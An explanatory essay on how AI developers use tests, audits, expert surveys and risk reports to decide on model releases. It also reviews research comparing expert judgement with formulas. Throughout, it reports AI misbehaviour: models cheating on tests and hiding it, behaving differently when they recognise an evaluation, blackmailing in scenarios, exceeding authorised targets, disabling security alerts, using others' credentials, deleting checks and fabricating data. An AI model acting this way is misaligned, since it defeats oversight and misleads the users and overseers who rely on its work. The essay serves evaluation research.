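The difference came from the harness, the software that presents each game to the model and carries information from one move to the next. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write when it uses the standard harness. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores came from different reasoning settings, but the settings explain little of the difference. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the standard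 harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the adapter.

ARC Prize sees the harnesses as serving two separate purposes. The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A company that wants to rule out a dangerous ability would need something like the adapter, because customers and attackers will have those features too. Scores from the two harnesses can't be meaningfully compared with each other, but according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, set Astra's 99.9% beside a score of 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness.

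Scoring rules leave just as much room for judgement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems' abilities, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model often cheated, for example by exploiting faults in the test, and METR (2026) detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. The time horizon METR estimated depended on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating.

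| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the test's reliable range |

Each row is defensible. A model that cheats has not done the task, so counting the attempt as a failure seems fair. But the model might have been able to do the task without cheating, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving it out avoids both problems but removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. If a company had set its threshold at 40 hours, the model would pass under the first row and fail under the other two.

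Writing the scoring rule down in advance would stop the company from picking the row it likes. It would not have solved METR's problem, though, because METR already had a standard rule that counts cheating as failure, and it still did not consider the resulting 11.3 hours robust. METR instead looked at other test scores that OpenAI had shared and at the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and judged from these that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement.

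### Whether the tasks measure the right thing

A company can score a test without error and still measure the wrong property, as with the test that rewards a model for refusing every conversation about suicide. This is a particular problem for tests of behaviour. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, contrasts tests of what models can do with tests of whether they will misbehave. A model that writes a working attack during a test, without having seen the answer beforehand, has shown that it can write one, but testers who see a model stay within its limits 500 times still have to infer what it will do the next time.

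For some behaviours, experts disagree about the right answer. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies. They agreed poorly because their clinical approaches differed in whether they prioritised safety, keeping the person engaged or cultural context. A company whose graders put safety first might pass a different model from a company whose graders put engagement first, even if every grader worked carefully. A company may not know that it chose between these priorities when it hired its graders.

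A test's name can also suggest a broader ability than its tasks measure. ARC Prize designed its tests to measure the gap between current AI and artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra closed that gap on this test with a near-perfect score, but ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

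### Whether behaviour carries over to real use

According to *A Framework for Eval Awareness*, a good evaluation should elicit the same behaviour the model would show in deployment. It can fail because the model recognises the test. It can also fail because the test imitates the wrong situation, even if the model is completely fooled.

Many safety tests consist of one message and one reply, so they don't represent the long conversations people have with chatbots. Every message in the romance-scam example from Anthropic's November 2026 research would pass a test that graded each one separately.

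Other research from the same autumn supports Anthropic's point. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) reports that when researchers spread a harmful request over a conversation, the rate of unsafe replies rose with each turn. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulated teenagers who varied in how much they disclosed and in whether they accepted help or argued with the chatbot. Pushback made the chatbots more likely to fail on questions of diagnosis, medication and substance misuse. A test that ended with the first reply would have recorded the chatbot setting a limit, but not its response when the teenager objected. Because the teenagers were simulated, these results also have to carry over to real ones.

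Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with, because adding realistic detail may not be enough. The usual worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test. *WARP* found this in web-browsing AI agents, using tests of whether they follow malicious instructions hidden in the content they read. On one test, telling the agents they were being evaluated reduced the rate of successful attacks by 10.9 percentage points. An unrelated note of the same length did not, which is good evidence that mentioning the evaluation caused the change.

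By contrast, Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which all six of the company's models examined did worse in a test than in real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well the models respected warnings in the test and in similar real situations taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

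Depending on the model, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their success seems to have depended on what they thought the test was for. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. This makes sense, since a model that takes a warning for a planted trick has a reason to ignore it. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in another model, which complied with requests far more often when it thought the user was testing its abilities than when it thought they were testing its boundaries.

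Hsu and Arnesen did not assign the guesses at random, so the cases in which models guessed correctly may have been easier. They also acknowledge that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample. Still, the result means that companies cannot assume a test score overstates how well a model will perform in use. A company that took these scores at face value could have wrongly held back a model.

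OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore useful for comparing models, but a release decision usually depends on whether one model is good enough. Suppose a new model respects warnings in 55% of test cases, and the gap between test and use is in the range that Hsu and Arnesen found. Its rate in real use could be from about 65% to 92%. If the company requires 80%, it cannot tell from the score whether the model meets that requirement. The company also cannot add a standard correction, because the gap varied so much between models.

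Evaluation awareness is probably increasing. OpenAI's system card, as thezvi quotes it, reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari, and admits that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys possible remedies, including making tests more like deployment and limiting what models learn about evaluation during training. Making tests realistic is difficult, however. OpenAI found that a model can recognise even a replay of a real conversation if the simulated tool responses are inconsistent, as Infobae reports.

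Good results can be hard to interpret. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that these failures were obvious enough for people to catch. It wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Release tests are an obvious case, since a company has a lot to gain from passing them.

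If the model fails the hacking test by giving usable help 12 times, the developers might train it to refuse those 12 requests and run the test again. Suppose it then gives usable help only twice and passes. The training may have taught it not to help with network attacks, or only to refuse those 12 requests and similar ones. The score would be the same either way. The 400 requests were originally a sample of what users might ask, but the model has now been trained on some of them, so a good result is no longer strong evidence of how it will respond to other requests.

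A company can weaken its test in this way without training on it. A model that fails on 2% of requests, twice the intended limit, has about a one in ten chance of passing. If the developers make ten versions with the same failure rate and test each on a fresh sample of 400 requests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. They could then release that version, believing they had fixed the problem.

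The problems and solutions in SWE-bench Verified were public, and many companies train their models on public code, so models could have seen the answers during training. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test during training rather than better programming. This exposure raised the scores while the faulty checks lowered them, and nobody could tell from a score how large either effect was.

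Training on badly designed tasks can also change how a model behaves on graded tasks in general. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks. It still refused to help with a terrorist plot in ordinary conversation, and would help with such things only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. A release test is a graded task, so it could be a poor guide to how such a model treats its users.

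It is often hard to tell whether developers have fixed a general problem or only the tested part of it. Anthropic found that models sometimes resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios. It has since reported substantial progress on those scenarios, but its researchers still find concerning behaviour when they explore a broad range of other simulated settings. The progress could be real and the remaining failures unrelated. To find out, the researchers would need to compare older and newer models on scenarios that played no part in training.

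### Harm outside the test

Companies mostly write fixed tests for failures they already know about. OpenAI says it often creates one after identifying a way that a model fails. A model can pass every such test and still fail in a way that nobody has seen. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that is set up incorrectly and cannot be solved within the permitted limits.

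OpenAI also wrote a new test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The new test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards of the released product, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a big improvement on a failure OpenAI already knew about. How well the result predicts Astra's behaviour in use depends on whether Astra had trained on similar tasks and on the number of cases, since even 300 clean runs would be consistent with a failure rate of about 1%.

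Broader tests would cover more harms, but they are harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that going from testing a model to testing a whole system, and then several agents, introduces many more sources of variation in the result. A test can also stop covering a danger it once covered, as Anthropic's tests of autonomy did when Claude Opus 4.6 saturated them.

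### What fixed tests do well

Fixed tests are very good at showing when a new model is worse than the last one. If the old model helped with 2 of the 400 requests and the new one helps with 15, the change probably comes from the model, because both got the same requests and the same grading. This is true even if the requests are unrepresentative and the grading is too strict. Testers who probed each model differently would find this comparison much harder.

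The same reasoning helps a company check whether a safeguard works. *SAFE-Teen* compared matched conversations with and without an instruction telling the chatbot to take the user's age into account. The instruction reduced the failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Real teenagers might produce quite different rates, but the instruction clearly helped in these conversations. It did not help enough with indirect signs of suicide risk, since the chatbots still failed to respond to 52% of them.

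Evaluators who know the weaknesses of tests still rely on them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to learn much about a model outside the specific settings of a test. But he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

A failed test can also justify a more confident conclusion than a passed one, at least for dangerous capabilities. A company that sees its model carry out an attack can conclude that the model is capable of it, whether or not the model knew it was being tested. This is a good reason to let such a failure block a release until the company has added safeguards. The argument is weaker for tests of behaviour, where OpenAI's models did worse in the test than in real use.

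Companies can renew their tests to slow the effects of Goodhart's law and saturation. ARC-AGI-3 is the third in its series, and OpenAI now favours tests whose tasks experts write privately, although these cost more to produce and grade. A new test has no earlier scores to compare with, so a company that replaces a test should run the old and new versions on the same model at least once. A company can also keep the grading scheme, threshold and consequence the same and ask outsiders to write 400 new requests for each release. The method would still be fixed before testing, but developers could not train on the requests. The outsiders would still need to know which kinds of failure to test for, so somebody would have to discover a new kind before they could write requests for it.

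## Open-ended testing and expert judgement as grounds for release

Companies often discover new kinds of failure when people use or attack a model without a list of tasks. This testing has no pass mark, so someone has to judge what the findings mean for the release.

### Looking for failures without a list

The simplest open-ended test is to use the model for ordinary work. OpenAI's *長時間稼働モデル時代の安全性とアラインメント* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited, monitored use by OpenAI's staff, the model failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not caught, and the company suspended access. Tests written for short tasks can miss such failures because a model that works for longer has more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI argues that monitoring also has to cover the outcome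 a whole sequence of actions is leading to, because checking each action separately is not enough.

OpenAI then wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model, and restored limited access with more monitoring. It found that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. It also concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do, so a company needs to be able to pause or withdraw a model after deploying it.

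Some failures are so odd that nobody is likely to write a test for them in advance. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* describes a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an AI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

Red teaming is the deliberate search for a system's failures. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, says it is good at spotting new threats because it emphasizes flexibility, creativity and diverse perspectives. She was writing about a competition in which OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding previously unreported vulnerabilities in two downloadable models. Specialists can go further than the public. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), GPT-6 Astra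 found unknown flaws in a hardened browser during expert-led testing and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. These findings helped lead OpenAI to conclude that Astra was at the Critical level.

Adversarial auditing usually uses AI agents to try to draw bad behaviour out of another model. According to HeadTopics, OpenAI's auditors have caught models using someone else's credentials to finish a task, deleting checks that blocked them, and making up substitute data without telling the user.

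### Why the findings don't give a rate

An auditor who catches a model making up data has shown that the model can do this, but not how often it will. Suppose auditors hold 200 conversations with a model and it misbehaves in 12 of them, or 6%. The failure rate in ordinary use could be far lower, because the auditors were trying to cause failures and kept going whenever they found a promising approach. It could also be higher, if the model mostly fails in situations the auditors never tried.

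The results also depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, as the news agency RBC-Ukraine notes in its account of OpenAI's work. If auditors find 12 failures in one model and 20 in its successor, the successor may be worse, or the auditors may have improved. A team would struggle to repeat even its own audit, because each question depends on the last answer and a model can answer the same question differently.

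An audit that finds no problems is especially hard to interpret. The 3/n bound on the failure rate doesn't apply, because the auditors' attempts are not a random sample. The model may also have recognised the audit. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tested Astra before its release, found so much evaluation awareness that it did not regard low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

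Companies can learn more by testing the auditors. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) gave some models a hidden behaviour and trained an AI auditor to find it. When they rewarded the auditor for each investigation separately, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or claim conclusions it had not established. Rewarding it for doing better than another investigation of the same model worked better, but they also had to include models with nothing hidden to keep false alarms rare. A company can use this method to measure how often its auditor misses a planted problem and how often it invents one. Real problems may be harder to find, however. Rosu and Wang cite another study, AuditBench, in which the auditing systems companies use largely failed against models hardened to resist them.

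A second team of auditors would help a company estimate how many failures remain. Biologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 20 distinct failures, another finds 15, and 5 appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's failures. If it also found a quarter of all the failures, the total is

20 × 15 / 5 = 60

The two teams have found 30 failures between them, so about 30 remain. The calculation assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to find. But both teams will tend to find the obvious failures, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate is still useful as a warning, since two teams with almost no overlap have probably missed many failures.

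Although an open-ended search is hard to repeat, other people can often check what it found. A second group of security experts could run Astra's attack on a fresh copy of the browser to see whether it works, without knowing how the first group found it. They could also question whether the attacks found justify the Critical level, which OpenAI defines partly by exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. It is a matter of judgement whether a browser and an operating system, along with whatever else the tests found, amount to "many".

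### Three approaches side by side

In December 2026 OpenAI compared fixed tests, observation of models in training and use, and adversarial auditing. The table shows how they differ.

| Approach | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Comparing generations of models, noticing when one gets worse, checking repairs | They cover only known risks in chosen settings, and models may recognise them |
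| Observation in training and use | Seeing behaviour across a wider range of tasks, including behaviour nobody expected | People may notice a failure only after it has done harm |
| Adversarial auditing | Finding problems that ordinary use and fixed tests rarely reveal | It does not show how often the problems occur in use |

OpenAI claims that the three together provide "stronger evidence of model alignment than any one can alone". This is plausible, but how much stronger the evidence is depends on whether they miss the same flaws. Suppose each approach has a 30% chance of missing a particular flaw. If the chances are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But if the model always recognises a test, and the flaw disappears when it does, the fixed tests and the audit will both miss it. The chance of missing the flaw is then 30%, since only observation can catch it.

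Observation is therefore especially valuable when evaluation awareness is high, but it comes late. During training, OpenAI tracks signs of misbehaviour and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or stop a training run. The best evidence of how a model behaves with customers comes from deploying it. A company can observe the model earlier by deploying it to its own staff first, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, but staff who know they are using an unreleased model may not use it as customers would.

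None of the three approaches includes a method for combining the results. OpenAI based its claim that GPT-6 Astra is more resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) on both offline tests and a programme of internal and external attacks. Someone still had to decide how many successful attacks were tolerable and whether the repairs had fixed the underlying problem. Weedon asks how red-team findings are used in decisions and who decides what counts as evidence.

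### Who weighs the evidence

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, describes in some detail how the company decided which safeguards the model needed. Three specialist teams tested the model for dangerous capabilities and wrote a report, which another team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised. Anthropic also consulted outside experts before its Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the decision. When versions of the model from different points in training scored differently, the teams used the highest score so that they would not miss an ability that had appeared earlier but was weaker in the final version.

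OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to the public. The company has also introduced safety cases. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions these bodies examine.

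In 2023, OpenAI described a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which had to approve either company's decision to deploy a model above a certain level of capability. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. The arrangement could bring in experts who had not built the model, but Microsoft had a financial interest in OpenAI's models because it sold products based on them. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become embedded assessors, though researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider their access too narrow.

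These arrangements can catch mistakes in a report before anyone acts on it. But a committee that receives a summary can review only what is in it, and for Opus 4.6 an important part of the evidence was a short staff survey.

### The survey behind Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic needed to show that Opus 4.6 was below a threshold it called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. A model above the threshold might speed up AI research so much that people could not manage the consequences. If Opus 4.6 had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case about the risks and what it was doing about them.

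The company had fixed tests for this, but Opus 4.6 had saturated most of them. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical commentary on the system card, reports that in one test an experimental harness helped the model reach a 427-fold speed-up, where the threshold was 100. That test can therefore no longer help to rule out that the model can replace a researcher. The result does not show that it can, because a researcher also has to choose problems, work with colleagues and notice when a project is going wrong over several weeks.

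Anthropic therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. The system card reports that none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate entry-level research or engineering roles with current or near-future tools. METR reviewed the evidence after the release and found it much weaker than this unanimous answer from people who know the job well would suggest.

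METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey in detail. The key question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result if all 16 had put the chance at 40%, even though a 40% risk is not very low.

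The result was not unanimous at first. Five of the 16 gave a different answer, and Anthropic asked them what they had meant. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. That may well be true. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges, and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, so it would not have corrected the answer of someone who misread the question and understated the risk.

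One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a negative. METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in its original review. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR dropped the complaint from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct its report.

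The wording of the survey may also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and it opened by telling employees that their answers would be one of the main inputs to that decision. The table with the key question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the wording and the small number of respondents minor problems. It was more concerned that people are bad at judging how AI affects their own work, which it had found in earlier experiments with software developers. Anthropic staff's estimates of how much Opus 4.6 increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026).

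Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in Anthropic's argument. The company treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for automation in other dangerous fields, but did not show that AI research would be automated first. It also assumed that full automation was the ability to worry about. METR pointed out that a model could greatly accelerate AI progress by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction. An employee could correctly answer that such a model cannot replace a researcher, even though it is already dangerous.

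METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It said it would likely have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. Evidence from after the release persuaded it, including METR's own test results and the absence of credible reports, over months of public use, that the model had automated any key field of research. Anthropic did not have this evidence when it decided to release the model. The release may have been right, but the fact that nothing went wrong afterwards does not mean the case for it was good enough at the time.

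METR recommended several repairs:

- Add an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let people give any percentage.
- Survey more people, and report what access they had to the model and for how long.
- Use neutral wording instead of presenting the survey as a way to rule something out.
- Track other signs of acceleration, such as the efficiency of algorithms and spending on AI research.

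Most of these would take very little effort. They would also make the judgement easier to check without replacing it with a rule. With numerical answers, for example, a reader could see whether 16 people broadly agreed or whether one of them was seriously worried.

Anthropic relied on judgement partly because it considered the threshold very high and did not think that Opus 4.6 had the broad, coherent and collaborative problem-solving skills of a research engineer. It said that it might build longer tasks, but that evaluations might also need to depend more on experts, as they already did for other risks. It acknowledged that some respondents thought the model could already meet the threshold with sufficiently powerful tools. It had also promised sabotage risk reports for all models more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its compliance would not depend on such "difficult and subjective assessments".

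A second group of experts could have checked a lot before the release. They could have read the questions and original answers, spoken to the five employees, and given a neutral version of the survey to 16 other people. They would have found the missing answer in an afternoon. Checking the employees' impressions would have been harder, because outsiders would have had to work with the model for weeks. METR got the survey questions and other private material only in March, a month after the release, and Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing its review. Anthropic allowed publication and removed nothing, but METR wants such powers limited in future to removing sensitive information.

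The commentator thezvi reached a similar view in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He thought Anthropic was correct to release the model, but that its process was breaking down and was not on track to reliably get the right answer for a later, stronger model.

### From thresholds to risk reports

A few weeks after the release, Anthropic changed the policy that had made it look for a yes or no answer. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), these included a promise to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready.

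Anthropic (2026) says the old policy made it develop stronger safeguards, such as filters that block requests about biological weapons, but that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its main example is biology, where its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use them to argue convincingly that the risk is low. Passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such a trial finishes, more powerful models are available.

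When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it added safeguards. This reduces the risk of wrongly releasing a model, but the company found it hard to persuade competitors and governments to act on a threshold when it was itself unsure whether a model had crossed it.

The company gave two further reasons, which have little to do with the quality of tests. Governments had acted more slowly than it hoped, and some of the safeguards it had planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Ambiguous test results are a reason to change how a company assesses danger, but these two reasons concern what it promises to do about that danger. Someone who accepts that experts must interpret the evidence could still want the company to promise a pause if those experts conclude that the danger is too high.

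Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, puts more weight on Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. A system card mainly describes one model at its release, while a Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's models, including those it uses only internally. The report considers the company's safeguards as well as what the models can do, and gives an overall level of risk for each danger.

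Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, rated the risk from automated research "very low". It rated the risks from both sabotage by AI models and known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and rated new types of weapon "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It concluded that the company's development and deployment of AI so far passed a cost-benefit test for society.

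These ratings can reflect evidence that a capability threshold leaves out, but they are harder to prove wrong. Without numbers, an outsider cannot tell how much worse "very low but not negligible" is than "very low", or which rating would stop a release. A second group could check the facts behind each rating and then give its own ratings without seeing Anthropic's. If the two groups disagreed, readers would at least know how much the ratings depended on who gave them.

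In certain circumstances, the policy requires outside review of Risk Reports by experts who have no major conflicts of interest and see the report with few or no redactions. In February, Anthropic said that its current models did not yet require this, although it was already running pilots. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, by August the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could ask for a review of that month's report but had not done so. He also thought that Anthropic conceded several objections in the report without changing its conclusions. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July, so reviewers need to note which version applied when the company made its decision.

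Fixed tests of autonomy were even less useful for Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a third-party summary of results for the two models, compares them on a hard version of a task in speeding up low-level code. With the standard harness, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up and Mythos Preview a 399-fold one. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 had passed that mark only with experimental tools.

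The Mythos Preview system card also required a judgement about two conflicting results. The model seemed less inclined to misbehave than Opus 4.6, but its greater capabilities created new risks. If a model misbehaves half as often but does three times as much damage each time, the expected harm rises by half. A second group could rerun the tests of how often Mythos Preview misbehaves, but it would have to estimate the damage itself, and two careful groups' estimates could differ by far more than a factor of three.

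### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also relied on judgement when it decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but that judgement went against its commercial interest. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model fell short in staying within its scope and authorisation, and in how it reported its work to users.

Jain's trade-off between scope and laziness arises when a model meets an obstacle. Suppose a user asks a model to repair a program, but the model cannot open a folder it needs. A lazy model gives up, while a persistent one looks for another way in. This helps if the folder was locked by accident but is a serious problem if someone locked it on purpose. OpenAI had to decide whether GPT-6.1 Astra's improvement on laziness outweighed its failures to respect limits.

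Even if a company set a separate threshold for each property, it would still have to decide how many abandoned tasks are as bad as one unauthorised action. That number depends on how the model is used, since a model that oversteps can do far more harm when working on a hospital's computers than when helping with a student's essay.

Jain gave no score or threshold in the statement, so outsiders could not tell how far the model fell short, or whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, would have met the same standard. OpenAI gave up the benefits of a launch by holding the model, which makes self-serving bias less likely, but the decision could still have been wrong.

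A second group of experts could have tested this by reviewing records of both models doing the same tasks, without knowing which model produced which record. They could have marked every action that exceeded the user's permission and every misleading report to the user. If GPT-6.1 Astra did clearly worse, the hold would look justified. If the two did equally badly, either OpenAI had raised its standard or one of the two decisions was probably wrong. The experts could have told OpenAI how often laziness and unauthorised actions occurred, but they could not have settled how much laziness is worth accepting to prevent one unauthorised action.

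For GPT-6.2, OpenAI reported fixed tests of whether agents bypass explicit restrictions and whether models mislead users about obstacles they could not overcome. These tests cover much of what Jain found wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders have more evidence for judging whether OpenAI was right to release GPT-6.2.

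## How accurate expert judgement is beside fixed rules

OpenAI's decision to hold GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4.6 both depended on people's judgement of mixed evidence. AI companies have made too few such decisions to show how often these judgements are right. But psychologists have compared experts with formulas in other fields for almost a century, and the results mostly favour the formulas.

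### Meehl's question

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert or a formula predicts better when both have the same information. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison back to a 1928 study of parole in Illinois. A sociologist took 21 facts about each of 3,000 prisoners, such as age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists with access to the same facts also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every prisoner.

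Meehl's question is about how to combine evidence, not how to gather it, so a formula can use an expert's impressions as some of its inputs. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, a researcher built a 30-item scale from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, and many of the items were clinical opinions. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who recovered fully, while the psychiatric staff at their case conference did so for 52%. Among patients who did not improve, the scale was right for 85% and the staff for 49%.

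Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* describes a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each biopsy, and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients would live, but a formula using the features they had recorded did. The doctors had identified useful information but failed to combine it into an accurate judgement.

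An AI company could likewise hire the best attackers it can find, let them probe the model however they like, and still use a written rule to decide from their findings whether to release it.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared expert judgement with formulas as ways of combining evidence about people's health and behaviour. The studies covered subjects from medical diagnosis to success at work. In each one, the experts and the formula made predictions about the same people, and the formula had no information that the experts lacked. In most of the studies the experts had extra information, which gave them an advantage.

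An analysis of 136 studies found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Grove and Meehl, who described the analysis before its full publication, counted a study as a win for one side if its lead was at least as large as the gap between being right 60% and 50% of the time. The formula won 64 studies, the experts won 8, and the other 64 were roughly a draw. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and the experts' extra information. More experienced experts did little or no better against the formula than less experienced ones.

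### How crude a formula can be

A statistician normally builds a formula by finding the weights that would have worked best on past cases. To find out what happens when the weights are bad, Dawes and a colleague took several existing studies and kept only the direction of each factor (whether a higher value should raise or lower the prediction). They drew the weights at random, ten thousand times for each study. They also tried giving every factor the same weight.

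The table shows how closely each method's predictions matched what happened, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The "imitation" column gives results for formulas that the researchers fitted to the judges' past judgements, without using the real outcomes.

| Prediction | Judges | Imitation of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient is neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
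| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that researchers had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Formulas with equal weights were more accurate than the judges in every row of the table. The pattern is hard to dismiss, although some of the evidence is limited. For example, the 0.19 for Oregon's admissions committee comes from only 23 students.

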